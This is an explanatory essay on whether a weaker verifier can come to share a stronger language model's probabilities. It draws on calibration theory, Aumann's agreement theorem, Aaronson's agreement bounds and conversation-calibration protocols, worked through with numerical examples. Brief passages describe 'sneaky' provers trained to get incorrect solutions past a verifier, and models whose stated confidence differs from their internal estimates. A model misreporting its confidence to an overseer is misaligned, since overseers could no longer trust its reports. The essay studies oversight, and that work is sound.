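# Can a weaker verifier come to share a stronger model's probabilities over answers?

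## What it means to share a probability

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a statement is to be true. People often take probabilities from a source better able to work them out. Patients take them from surgeons, house buyers from surveyors, and many people now from language models, the programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in chatbots. The recipient can usually check part of the reasoning behind the number but could not have produced that reasoning alone.

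Several fields study what such checking can achieve. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about reasoners who exchange estimates. Under one of these, the agreement theorem, two rational reasoners with the same starting assumptions cannot knowingly keep different probabilities. Complexity theorists study how a weak computer can check the claims of a powerful one. AI researchers run experiments in which small models, or people with limited time, judge the answers of larger models. Much of this work aims to get the weaker party to accept the right answer. Whether checking can also bring that party to the stronger party's probabilities, and for good reasons, is a separate and harder question.

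The weaker verifier is a person or a smaller model that can check steps or evidence but could not find the answer alone. The stronger model has more computation, knowledge or evidence, and the verifier is meant to come to share its probabilities.

### More evidence, or more computation

A stronger model may have seen something that the verifier has not, or it may have worked out more from what both have seen. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that runs a known program and whose output nobody has read yet. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, more reasoning will not reveal it. The program might instead compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which more reasoning would reveal even though nobody has calculated it yet.

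For the coin, Bayes' theorem is the standard way to turn a prior (the probability someone holds before new evidence) into a posterior (the probability they hold afterwards). Suppose the prior for heads is 0.5, and a witness who is right four times in five reports heads. The posterior is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If the model has heard the witness and the verifier has not, the model's probability is 0.8 and the verifier's is still 0.5. Passing on the report brings the verifier to 0.8 too, provided the verifier can tell the report is genuine.

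Standard probability theory leaves no room for doubt about a mathematical fact, such as whether a particular far-off digit of π is a 7. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm for reasoners who have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know. If there is no quick way to predict such digits, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that one of them is a 7. A verifier that assigns 0.1 to this claim has the same evidence as a model that has computed the digit and so assigns 0 or 1. Their probabilities differ because only the model has done the computation, and neither has made a mistake.

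*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sharper case, from cryptography, to argue that information depends on the observer's computing power. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret, the seed, into a long string of bits that no feasible computation can tell from coin tosses. An observer with limited computing power can do no better than assign 0.5 to the next bit unless it is given the seed, which lets it compute the bit. An observer with unlimited time could instead try every seed until one fitted the bits so far. For a limited verifier, a short message containing the seed can replace this search, because the seed is hard to find but easy to test.

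### What a check guarantees

In computer science, a good check is complete, meaning that a true claim can be made to pass, and sound, meaning that a false claim fails, except with small probability, however cleverly someone argues for it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapts these properties to language models that solve grade-school maths problems. A "helpful" prover, the model that offers the solution, should produce correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no "sneaky" prover of the same model family should be able to get an incorrect solution accepted. Neither property holds perfectly for neural networks, so the researchers measured how often the verifier accepted good solutions and how often particular attacks led it to accept incorrect ones.

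Their verifier read the same problems as the prover, so its only disadvantage was lower ability. In many earlier experiments, the stronger side had read a story that the judge had not, and could prove its points with verified quotations. Success in those experiments is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can follow a hard derivation.

Although the verifier in that study gives each solution a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, perfect completeness and soundness would make every score 0 or 1, because each solution is either right or wrong. Deciding whether to accept a solution therefore can't lead the verifier to a probability of 0.7. To reach that, it would have to check the claim that the probability is 0.7.

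### A thousand questions

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the questions to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write this as E[y | p(x) = v] = v, which means that among the questions x given the value v, the outcome y (1 for true, 0 for false) averages v. Whether a forecaster is calibrated depends on the reference distribution, which is the population the questions come from.

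Suppose a model and a verifier each estimate the probability that the answer is yes for 1,000 yes/no questions. The model gives 0.9 for 500 of them, and the answer is yes for 450 of those. It gives 0.3 for the other 500, and the answer is yes for 150. The verifier cannot tell the two groups apart and gives 0.6 for every question, and the answer is yes for 600 of the 1,000. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities differ by 0.3 on every question.

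Squared error, also known as the Brier score, tells them apart. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², and lower is better.

| Forecaster | Probability | Questions | True | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 0.09 |
| Model | 0.3 | 500 | 150 | 0.21 |
| Model, overall | | 1,000 | 600 | 0.15 |
| Verifier | 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.24 |

In the first row, 450 questions each contribute a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 and 50 each contribute 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 45, or 0.09 per question. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) splits the squared error into a calibration term, which is zero for both parties here, and a refinement term, which is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the fraction true in each group. This gives the verifier's squared error per question directly, as 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

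The difference between the two errors, 0.09, is exactly the mean squared gap between the two parties, 0.3². To see why, let m be the model's probability, v the verifier's and y the outcome. Then

(v − y)² = (v − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(v − m)(m − y).

We average this over all the questions. Within each of the model's groups, v − m is constant and m − y averages to zero because the model is calibrated, so the last term also averages to zero. This leaves 0.24 = 0.09 + 0.15.

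The result holds only if the verifier has no information that the model lacks. A verifier that had looked up all 1,000 answers would have a squared error of 0, and its mean squared distance from the model would be 0.15, due entirely to the model's own error. Matching the model's probabilities improves the verifier's forecasts only where the model's are more accurate.

### Five aims that are easy to confuse

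"Agreeing with the model" can mean any of the following, and the same 1,000 questions pull them apart.

1. Accepting correct answers. The model's numbers favour "yes" on the first 500 questions and "no" on the rest, which is right 800 times. A verifier that adopts those answers is also right 800 times and need not hold any probabilities.
2. Being calibrated. The verifier achieves this with a flat 0.6, without telling any question from any other.
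3. Matching the number the model states. Copying is enough, and no checking takes place. If the model exaggerated and stated 1 and 0 in place of 0.9 and 0.3, the copying verifier would lose its calibration. Its squared error would be 0.20, still better than the 0.24 of the calibrated verifier that copied nobody.
4. Matching what the model believes. Suppose the model's internal estimates were 0.9 and 0.3 but it stated 0.6 throughout. The verifier would agree with every statement and be 0.3 away from every belief, and a calibration test of the statements would find nothing wrong.
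5. Matching the true frequency. The 500 questions at 0.9 might consist of 250 of a kind that is always true and 250 of a kind that is true four times in five. The model would still be calibrated, and a verifier that matched it perfectly would still miss the finer numbers, 1 and 0.8.

### Stated numbers and beliefs

A verifier can share a model's beliefs only if the model has beliefs. Philosophers call degrees of belief credences, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, judge it plausible that language models have them but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers mainly estimate a model's credences by asking it for a number, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by looking up the probability it assigns to "True" as the next word. Keeling and Street have doubts about all three methods. A stated number is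 randomly sampled, so it could have been different. The count of answers depends on settings that the user picks. Next-word probabilities apply to pieces of text rather than to the propositions that beliefs are about. Good calibration doesn't establish that a model has credences either, since a model could achieve it by imitating a calibrated person.

The probability a model gives an answer can depend heavily on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, holding each answer fixed and changing only the preceding text. The probability of the answer's words averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Some rise is expected, since an answer is likelier after the prompt it came from. But the ranking of answers also changed, and the chance that a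 right answer scored above a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Anyone who wants to match "the model's probability" therefore has to specify which preceding text they mean.

Other studies look inside the network. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the internal activity of small open models that tracks how often the model gets a question right, with a correlation of 0.80 in one of them. The model's stated confidence follows another direction, almost at right angles to the first. This suggests that the model has a sound internal estimate of its accuracy, even though the confidence it states is unreliable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a less hopeful result for Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google, in which internal activity just before the answer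 separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly (0.59, where 0.5 is chance). A verifier with perfect access to that signal would know how confident the model was but little about whether it was right.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the word probabilities for the same answers. On that evidence, a model's stated confidence, its word probabilities and its accuracy are three different quantities. The models with the largest gaps are small by 2026 standards, though, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest models.

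### Whether there is a true frequency to match

Gopalan and Hu write p*(x) for the probability of "yes" given the full description x of a case. We can observe outcomes, but not p*. A forecaster's squared error may be large because the outcomes are random or because they follow a fixed rule too complicated for it to learn, and the error alone does not show which. For a yes/no question about a digit of π, p* is 0 or 1, even if 0.1 is a sensible probability for the verifier to give.

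Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability depends on a method of prediction, including a choice of what to leave out. For example, doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who sorted patients into other categories would have reached a different figure, and both figures could be calibrated. We can avoid this ambiguity in a theorem by fixing the description and the population in advance. But they aren't fixed in advance when forecasting for one patient, so "the true frequency" means little until the two parties agree on how to describe the case.

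### Single answers and combinations of answers

Two parties can agree on the probability of each single answer (the marginal probabilities) but disagree on the probabilities of combinations of answers (the joint probabilities). Suppose a bill becomes law if both houses pass it, and two parties each give a probability of 0.5 to each house passing it. One party thinks the two votes will go the same way, so it gives the bill a 0.5 probability of becoming law. The other treats the votes as independent and gives it 0.25.

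A verifier can match a model's joint probabilities only if the model has a consistent set. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested models for consistency by computing how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against their forecasts of events drawn from stock returns. If the forecasts are consistent, no such profit is possible. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial inconsistency, which grew as the logical links between the events became richer.

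The strongest recent models do better, at least on small problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of a claim, and separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it, such as how likely a source is to be careful and how likely the claim is in either case. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, showed inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, though GPT-6.1 Sol's were very small. A verifier that checks such a model's separate probabilities and combines them can reach a different number from the model's direct answer, even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

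A model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the true probabilities as from its own reassembled ones (0.34 versus 0.08 in log-odds). Many of the items described the evidence only in words such as "usually", so reasonable estimates could differ.

### Three questions to put to every case

To share the model's probability, a verifier that has not read a document the model has read needs the document or a trustworthy report of it. If both have read all the evidence, the verifier needs a way to follow reasoning that it could not have found on its own.

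Whether the model and the verifier are both calibrated depends on the reference distribution of questions. The verifier's flat 0.6 is calibrated only on an even mix of the two groups. If nine questions in ten came from the first group, 84% of the answers would be true. The model would still be calibrated, but the verifier's 0.6 would be too low.

A verifier and a model may agree on a fixed list of questions, on most questions drawn from some population, or on every question that anyone could ask, including combinations of questions. Averages can hide which questions the agreement covers. For example, a mean squared gap of 0.09 between their probabilities may come from a gap of 0.3 on every question, or from perfect agreement on eight questions in nine and a gap of 0.9 on the ninth.

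## Two reasoners with a common prior exchange estimates

Suppose two people start with the same probabilities for everything, and each then learns something the other does not. They may now give different probabilities for the same statement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Neither person needs to know what evidence the other has seen.

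For the two numbers to be common knowledge, both people must know them, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. This happens if they tell each other their numbers and trust each other.

Aumann shows why mere knowledge is too weak with an example that has four equally likely states of the world, pictured here as cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card, and the statement in question is "the card is 1 or 4". Alice learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is card 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has received.

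The card is 1. Alice knows it is 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Alice can work out Bob's number because he would say 1/3 whether the card was 1 or 2. Bob can work out Alice's because she would say 1/2 whether the card was low or high. So each knows the other's number, and the numbers differ. But Bob thinks the card might be 3. If it were, Alice would not know whether it was 3 or 4, so she would not know whether Bob's number was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore does not know that Alice knows his number, so the numbers are not common knowledge.

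To prove this, let P be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. We can divide P into the groups of states that Alice cannot tell apart. If her probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in every group, so the event's probability over all of P is also q₁. Dividing P into Bob's groups shows in the same way that the event's probability over P is his number, q₂. The event has only one probability over P, so q₁ = q₂.

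### Taking turns to state a number

Alice and Bob can make their probabilities common knowledge by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied a conversation in which two people take turns stating their current probability. After each statement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have given a different number, and recalculates. If there are only finitely many things each person could have learned, the two always reach the same probability.

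With the cards, the conversation takes three statements.

| Statement | What the listener learns | Alice's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before talking) | | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this for any card | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | The card is not 4, which Alice already knew | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | The card is not 3, or she would now have said 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

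Alice gives the same estimate twice, and Bob learns something only from the second. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such repetition can last for any number of steps, by constructing, for any n, a case in which the two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree at step n.

Several rounds may be necessary because a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann imagines two people predicting the next toss of a coin, who both start out considering every possible bias equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 after one toss that lands heads, and also after four tosses with three heads. Someone who has seen a single tail and hears "2/3" should move to 1/2 in the first case and to 4/7 in the second. If neither person knows how many tosses the other saw, they have to keep exchanging estimates.

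Forty years later, the same two economists proved in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) that almost any finite list of alternating probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians. In one of their examples, each person says 1/4 twice, so that they appear to agree, and then both say 3/4. The one exception is that if a speaker says 0 or 1, the listener must adopt that number at once, because claiming certainty amounts to claiming a proof.

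An observer can therefore learn very little from a transcript of numbers about how well the speakers reasoned. A verifier that moves step by step towards a model's probability might be drawing the right inference from each statement or simply giving in, and either could produce the same numbers.

### How long the conversation takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proves that two people with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other, except with some small probability δ, however much each of them knows. He had expected to find that real people disagree because reaching agreement could take too long, but he found the opposite.

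The proof rests on the same piece of algebra that linked the model's and the verifier's squared errors over the 1,000 questions. Let y be the quantity the two are estimating, which for a yes/no question is 1 or 0. Alice states her estimate a, and Bob then revises his own to b. Averaging over the common prior,

E[(y − a)²] = E[(y − b)²] + E[(b − a)²].

The cross term again averages to zero, this time because b is the average of y given everything Bob knows, including the number a that Alice just stated.

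So Bob's squared error after listening is lower than Alice's by exactly the mean squared gap between them. When Bob replies and Alice revises, her new error is lower than his by the new mean squared gap, and so on down the conversation. As long as the two are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message lowers the error by at least δε². The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. (Aaronson tracks the average of the squared estimates, which rises by the same amount as the error falls.)

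Two people need at most 1,000 messages to agree within 0.1 nine times in ten, and at most 64 to agree within 0.25 three times in four. Aaronson remarks that the world would be very different if any two people could meet even the looser standard on global warming after talking for an hour.

The messages can also be very short. In another version of the protocol, the speaker says only whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an imaginary observer who has heard the conversation but has no private evidence. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant.

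Both guarantees are averages over the common prior, which serves here as the reference distribution. The two people can therefore expect to agree, but the theorem allows them to be far apart in some states that are unlikely under the prior. If the prior doesn't match how often states actually occur, those states could be common. Aaronson conjectures that getting within ε in every state can require a number of bits proportional to the total amount the two people know. Error also falls only on average. If the card had been 2, Bob would have heard the same three statements and moved from 1/3 to 1/2, further from the truth.

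Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Aaronson shows that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It may be higher or lower, depending on what else he knows, but she has no reason to expect him to stop halfway out of stubbornness, as a person might.

### Reasoners with limited computing power

To follow these rules exactly, Alice would have to average over every state of the world she considers possible. If a state takes 10,000 bits to describe, there could be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Aaronson therefore asks whether people with limited computing power could imitate the conversation by averaging over random samples of these states.

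If Alice says "high" when her estimate is above some threshold and "low" when it is below, a tiny sampling error can change what she says when her exact estimate is very close to the threshold. Aaronson solves this by having both parties add a little random noise to every number they state, which hides small errors. The noise at most doubles the bound on the number of messages, to 2/(δε²).

Before the conversation, Alice samples states that fit what she knows. For each of these, she samples states that Bob would consider possible if it were the true one. For each of those, she samples states that Bob would think she considers possible, and she continues for as many levels as there will be messages. When Bob states a number, she gives more weight to the sampled states in which he would probably have said it, and her new estimate is the weighted average of the answers in those states. Bob does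 the same with his own samples.

Even someone with unlimited computing power who could see the true state and the whole transcript could hardly tell whether the speakers were perfect Bayesians or samplers imitating them. The amount of computation does not depend on how much the two speakers know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ both equal to 1/2, a very loose standard that takes at most 16 messages, the procedure draws samples and evaluates answers more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ times, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson calls this impractical. He expects better methods to reduce it, partly because real people can probably imagine states that fit what they have already heard, so they need not sample blindly and discard most of the results.

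For a weaker verifier, the trouble lies less in this cost than in two abilities that Aaronson assumes:

- Given a complete description of a state of the world, each party can work out the answer to the question in that state.
- Each party can sample the states that fit its own evidence, and also the states that would fit the other's.

Assuming the first ability, working out the answer in a given state of the world, is harmless if the question is whether it will rain tomorrow and each state includes tomorrow's weather. But if the question is whether a far-off digit of π is a 7, the answer is the same in every state and working it out means computing the digit, so the assumption gives the verifier the ability it lacks. Aaronson notes that a good approximation is enough, but for a question of this kind even an approximation must usually be right about the digit. The second ability is also demanding,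 since the verifier would have to imagine what a more knowledgeable model might have seen.

Aaronson concludes that computing time is not a fundamental barrier to agreement, which is a fair reading for two people who can both evaluate the answer once they have the facts. He also describes an earlier result by the economist Robin Hanson about reasoners who know how a Bayesian would proceed but lack the computing power to do it. Under certain assumptions, if two of them knowingly disagree about the world, they must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world, such as a digit of π. Hanson's result attributes the disagreement to unfinished calculation but does not provide a way for them to resolve it through conversation.

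### Agreeing while ignoring the evidence

Even perfect Bayesians can agree on a poor estimate. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) give a simple example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. Alice and Bob each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and want to know whether the two bits differ. Alice's bit tells her nothing about Bob's, so she says 0.5. Bob says 0.5 for the same reason. They agree from the start, their estimates are common knowledge, and exchanging more estimates changes nothing. Yet their two bits together determine the answer, so either of them could have settled the question for the other by revealing a single bit.

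Two people who exchange estimates can agree on a different number from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence directly. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew this, and proved that such cases are rare. If we choose the prior at random, then with probability 1 exchanging estimates leads in one step to the same number as sharing all the evidence.

Suppose instead that Bob's bit is 1 with probability 0.51, while Alice's is still a fair coin toss. If Alice's bit is 0, she gives 0.51 as the probability that the bits differ, and if it is 1, she gives 0.49. Bob can now infer her bit from her estimate, so he knows whether the bits differ.

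But this works only if Alice states her number precisely. If she rounds to the nearest 10%, she says 50% either way and Bob learns nothing. They would also count as already agreeing under any standard that ignores gaps of 0.01. Although the failures are rare when people exchange exact numbers, people seldom exchange them.

### When agreement does imply accuracy

Frongillo and colleagues looked for a condition that rules out such failures. They call an estimate accurate if it is close to what Alice and Bob would believe after pooling all their evidence. Their condition is that the two people's evidence is substitutes, which means that Alice's evidence lowers the expected squared error less for someone who already has Bob's than for someone who does not.

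The two bits fail this test, but two people who heard the same witness pass it. The table uses the witness from the earlier coin toss, who is right four times in five.

| Expected squared error | Two random bits | Same witness |
|---|---|---|
| With nobody's evidence | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With Alice's evidence only | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| With Bob's evidence only | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| With both | 0 | 0.16 |
| Worth of Alice's evidence to someone with none | 0 | 0.09 |
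| Worth of Alice's evidence to someone with Bob's | 0.25 | 0 |

The full condition, called rectangle substitutes, also requires the inequality to hold after any narrowing of what Alice might have seen and what Bob might have seen, because a conversation narrows both.

Under this condition, agreement implies accuracy, however the two reasoners reach it. Let g be a quarter of the mean squared gap between their estimates. Frongillo and colleagues prove that each estimate's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate is then at most 10 times the cube root of g.

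We can show this by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. If the two estimates are nearly always close, Bob can nearly always guess which interval Alice's estimate is in, so learning the interval would hardly change his estimate. The rest of Alice's evidence would add little for an outsider who knew only the interval, since it could move the outsider's estimate only within that interval. Once Bob has learned the interval, he knows more than the outsider, so the rest adds no more for him, because the evidence consists of substitutes. Bob's estimate must therefore already be close to the pooled estimate.

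The guarantee is numerically weak. To guarantee a mean squared distance of at most 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1, g must be at most one billionth, which means the two estimates can typically differ by only about 0.00006. If they typically differ by 0.02, the bound is 0.46, which is worse than saying 0.5 every time. The actual distance may be much smaller than the bound, but when two forecasters agree to within a couple of percentage points, the theorem is not enough to conclude that they are accurate.

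If the inequality is violated by at most some amount on average, the bound increases by that amount, so a small violation weakens the guarantee only slightly. In the two-bit example, the violation and the squared distance from the pooled answer are both 0.25, so the bound cannot be improved in this case.

Frongillo and colleagues also point out that squared distance can be small even when a disagreement is important. If Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and Bob puts it at one in a hundred, the squared distance between their estimates is tiny. They extend the results to a family of other measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large in this example.

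Pieces of a derivation are often more like the two bits than like two reports from one witness. Whether the product of two numbers is positive depends on both signs. Someone who has checked one sign, and considers the other equally likely to be plus or minus, still gives a probability of 0.5 that the product is positive. If a verifier and a model had each checked a different factor, they could both give 0.5 and be no closer to the answer.

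### A verifier that has read the same problem

All these theorems are about ideal Bayesians who have different evidence but no unfinished reasoning. If a model and a verifier were ideal Bayesians with the same prior and had read the same maths problem, they would both be certain of the same answer without exchanging estimates. The theorems hold for such a pair, but they don't address a real verifier's difficulty, which is that its reasoning is unfinished.

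*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) treats these difficulties separately. A reasoner may lack information, computing power or time to communicate. Exact Bayesian calculation is intractable because it requires summing over a vast number of possibilities. Neyman, who co-authored the result on substitutes, places the chapter on agreement and accuracy under limits on communication.

We can make the theorems fit by treating the result of a calculation as if it were evidence. The verifier assigns equal probability to each value of the digit of π, and we imagine that the model has looked the digit up. The model reports a probability of 1 for a 7, and the rule about certainty requires the verifier to adopt that probability immediately, so the two agree even though the verifier hasn't checked anything.

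The same thing happens with less extreme probabilities. If the verifier knows that the model has all of the verifier's evidence and more, the model's probability already reflects everything the verifier could add. The verifier should therefore adopt that probability after a single message.

Copying is correct here because the theorems assume that Alice and Bob state their real estimates and calculate them without error, and that both facts are common knowledge. A verifier that can check some of a model's reasoning needs to check whether those assumptions hold, but it can't do so from the conversation. If the model states a false number, a verifier that follows the rules will draw false conclusions from it.

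The theorems give a standard for the case where the model's only advantage is more evidence. If the model is honest and competent and shares the verifier's prior, exchanging estimates brings the two close together quickly on average, without the model passing on everything it has read. The verifier's error falls as a result, though it may remain well above what the pooled evidence would allow.

### Where a common prior could come from

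Without a common prior, two reasoners may still disagree after sharing all their evidence. If the earlier witness, who is right four times in five, reports heads, someone whose prior for heads was 0.5 moves to 0.8. Someone whose prior was 0.1 moves to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.31. Both have calculated correctly from all the evidence, and each can see how the other got their number, so more discussion will not make their estimates agree.

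The case for a common prior goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admits that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. But he does not find this conclusive, because each may suspect the other of errors in calculating a posterior, such as the systematic biases that psychologists have found. This matters for a verifier because there is good reason to suspect such errors in both the verifier and the model.

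The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson defend the stronger conclusion that honest disagreement of this sort is irrational. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, they say that people with common priors would believe the same thing given the same information, and they call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Aaronson explains how their argument handles people who seem to have different priors. Something must have caused the difference, perhaps a teacher or a friend. Before that influence, the two people had the same prior, and the influence is more experience to update on. If we keep going back, we eventually reach differences in DNA. Someone who knows that other genes would have given them the opposite opinion should ask how confident they should be in their own.

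Aaronson doubts that people share a common prior. He argues that five-year-olds at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over all possible religions, and that nothing in physics, biology or neuroscience predicts that people should have one. He accepts that a common prior could be a useful idealisation without being literally true, but denies that it is useful for explaining why people disagree. The assumption requires an adult's beliefs to follow from the prior they had at two months old. It also leaves open what would determine the prior. Shared genes could not, because a prior that covers everything must also cover the chance of finding oneself an extraterrestrial, who should then have the same prior despite having different genes. One proposal gives higher probability to experiences that a shorter computer program could generate, but a program's length depends on the programming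 language, and the choice of language is arbitrary.

Aaronson also reports a further reply from Hanson, who imagines a "pre-prior", a distribution over the priors that a person might have ended up with, and asks why Alice should give her own prior more weight than Bob's. Aaronson answers that calculating what one would believe under someone else's prior is very different from adopting it. He concludes only that there may be more than one rational prior, not that every prior is equally rational.

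The argument from shared origins is even weaker for a person and a language model. Two people can trace their differences back through upbringing to a similar starting point, but a person and a network trained on text have no such point, and nobody can write down either one's prior to compare them. Hanson's question about why one should favour one's own prior still gives the verifier a reason for modesty, but not a way to choose which probability to adopt. More recent theorems replace the common prior with conversation calibration, which, unlike a prior, can be checked against outcomes. It requires each party to be calibrated given both its own current estimate and the other's last one.

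## A model and a person who are calibrated to each other's statements

A diagnostic model can learn from far more patients than any doctor will see, but a doctor can notice things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows how the two could exchange estimates until they agree on a probability. Each party has to keep a certain kind of good track record, but they don't need a common prior or exact Bayesian calculation.

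The doctor and the model discuss one patient a day, over many days:

1. The model receives the patient's data, and the doctor examines the patient.
2. The model states a probability that the patient has the disease.
3. The doctor replies with a probability, the model replies to that, and they continue to take turns.
4. They stop when two successive estimates differ by less than ε, which counts as ε-agreement.
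5. Both find out whether the patient has the disease, and the next day begins.

The model and the person exchange only numbers and share no evidence. The theorems assume nothing about how the patients are chosen, so they hold even if an opponent who has read every earlier conversation chooses each new patient.

### The condition on each party

Fix one of the model's rounds. On day t, let m be the model's estimate in that round, h the doctor's estimate just before it, and y the outcome (1 or 0). The model is conversation-calibrated if, in every round and for every pair of values v and v′,

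Σ 1[m = v] · 1[h = v′] · (m − y) = 0.

The sum runs over all days on which the conversation gets that far, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, the patient must turn out to have the disease on 70% of the days when the doctor gave 0.4 in round 2 and the model gave 0.7 in round 3. The doctor must meet the same condition in the even rounds.

A Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given everything it had seen, including the patient's data and the whole conversation. Conversation calibration only requires being right on average given the last two numbers. If each party uses ten possible values, there are 100 combinations of two numbers per round, so each can recur often enough to check. A conversation of ten statements could go in ten billion ways, almost none of which would recur. A doctor who regularly misses a symptom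 can still be conversation-calibrated, as long as the stated probabilities match the frequencies.

The full version sorts the other party's estimates into narrow intervals and allows small errors. Collina and colleagues measure the error by how far a party's estimates would have to move to become perfectly calibrated.

### Why longer conversations bring larger gains

Suppose the model assigns a 0.6 probability of disease to each of 100 patients, and 60 of them have the disease. The doctor examines them, assigns 0.9 to 40 of them and 0.4 to the rest, and is calibrated in both groups.

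| Patients | With the disease | Model's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Model's squared error | Doctor's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 60 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| All 100 | 60 | | | 0.24 | 0.18 |

In the first group, the doctor moves the estimate by 0.3 and the error falls by 0.3² = 0.09. In the second, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the error falls by 0.04. The algebra is the same as for two Bayesians. It requires only that the outcomes on those days average to the new estimate, which conversation calibration guarantees.

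Aaronson's bound therefore holds without the common prior. While more than a fraction δ of the days are unsettled, each new statement lowers the average squared error by at least ε²δ. The parties therefore agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days, which is 1,000 rounds at ε = δ = 0.1. This assumes a starting error of 1, but a calibrated forecaster's average squared error is at most 0.25, so about 250 more rounds are enough once the doctor has spoken.

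After k rounds, the error is lower than that of either party's first estimate by at least k(ε²δ − β), where β is an allowance for imperfect calibration that shrinks as the number of days grows. At ε = δ = 0.1 and with β close to 0, a 50-round conversation lowers the error by at least about 0.05. The improvement comes from changes to the estimate, not from talking itself. A conversation runs long only when calibrated parties keep changing the estimate substantially, and each of those changes is on average a correction.

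### Turning any predictor into a party to the conversation

The model needs no special design. Collina and colleagues describe a procedure, called a reduction, that wraps any existing predictor:

- In round 1, it passes on the predictor's own estimate unchanged.
- For each later round, and for each interval that the doctor's last estimate could fall in, it keeps a separate small program called a calibrator.
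- When the doctor says 0.4 in round 2, the calibrator for "round 2, about 0.4" supplies the reply.
- When the outcome arrives, every calibrator that spoke that day updates its records.

One very simple calibrator looks for two neighbouring probabilities, such as 0.41 and 0.42, where the lower one has so far been too low, if anything, and the higher one too high. It states either of them. Over 10,000 days, whatever the outcomes, its estimates stay within about 0.02 on average of a perfectly calibrated set.

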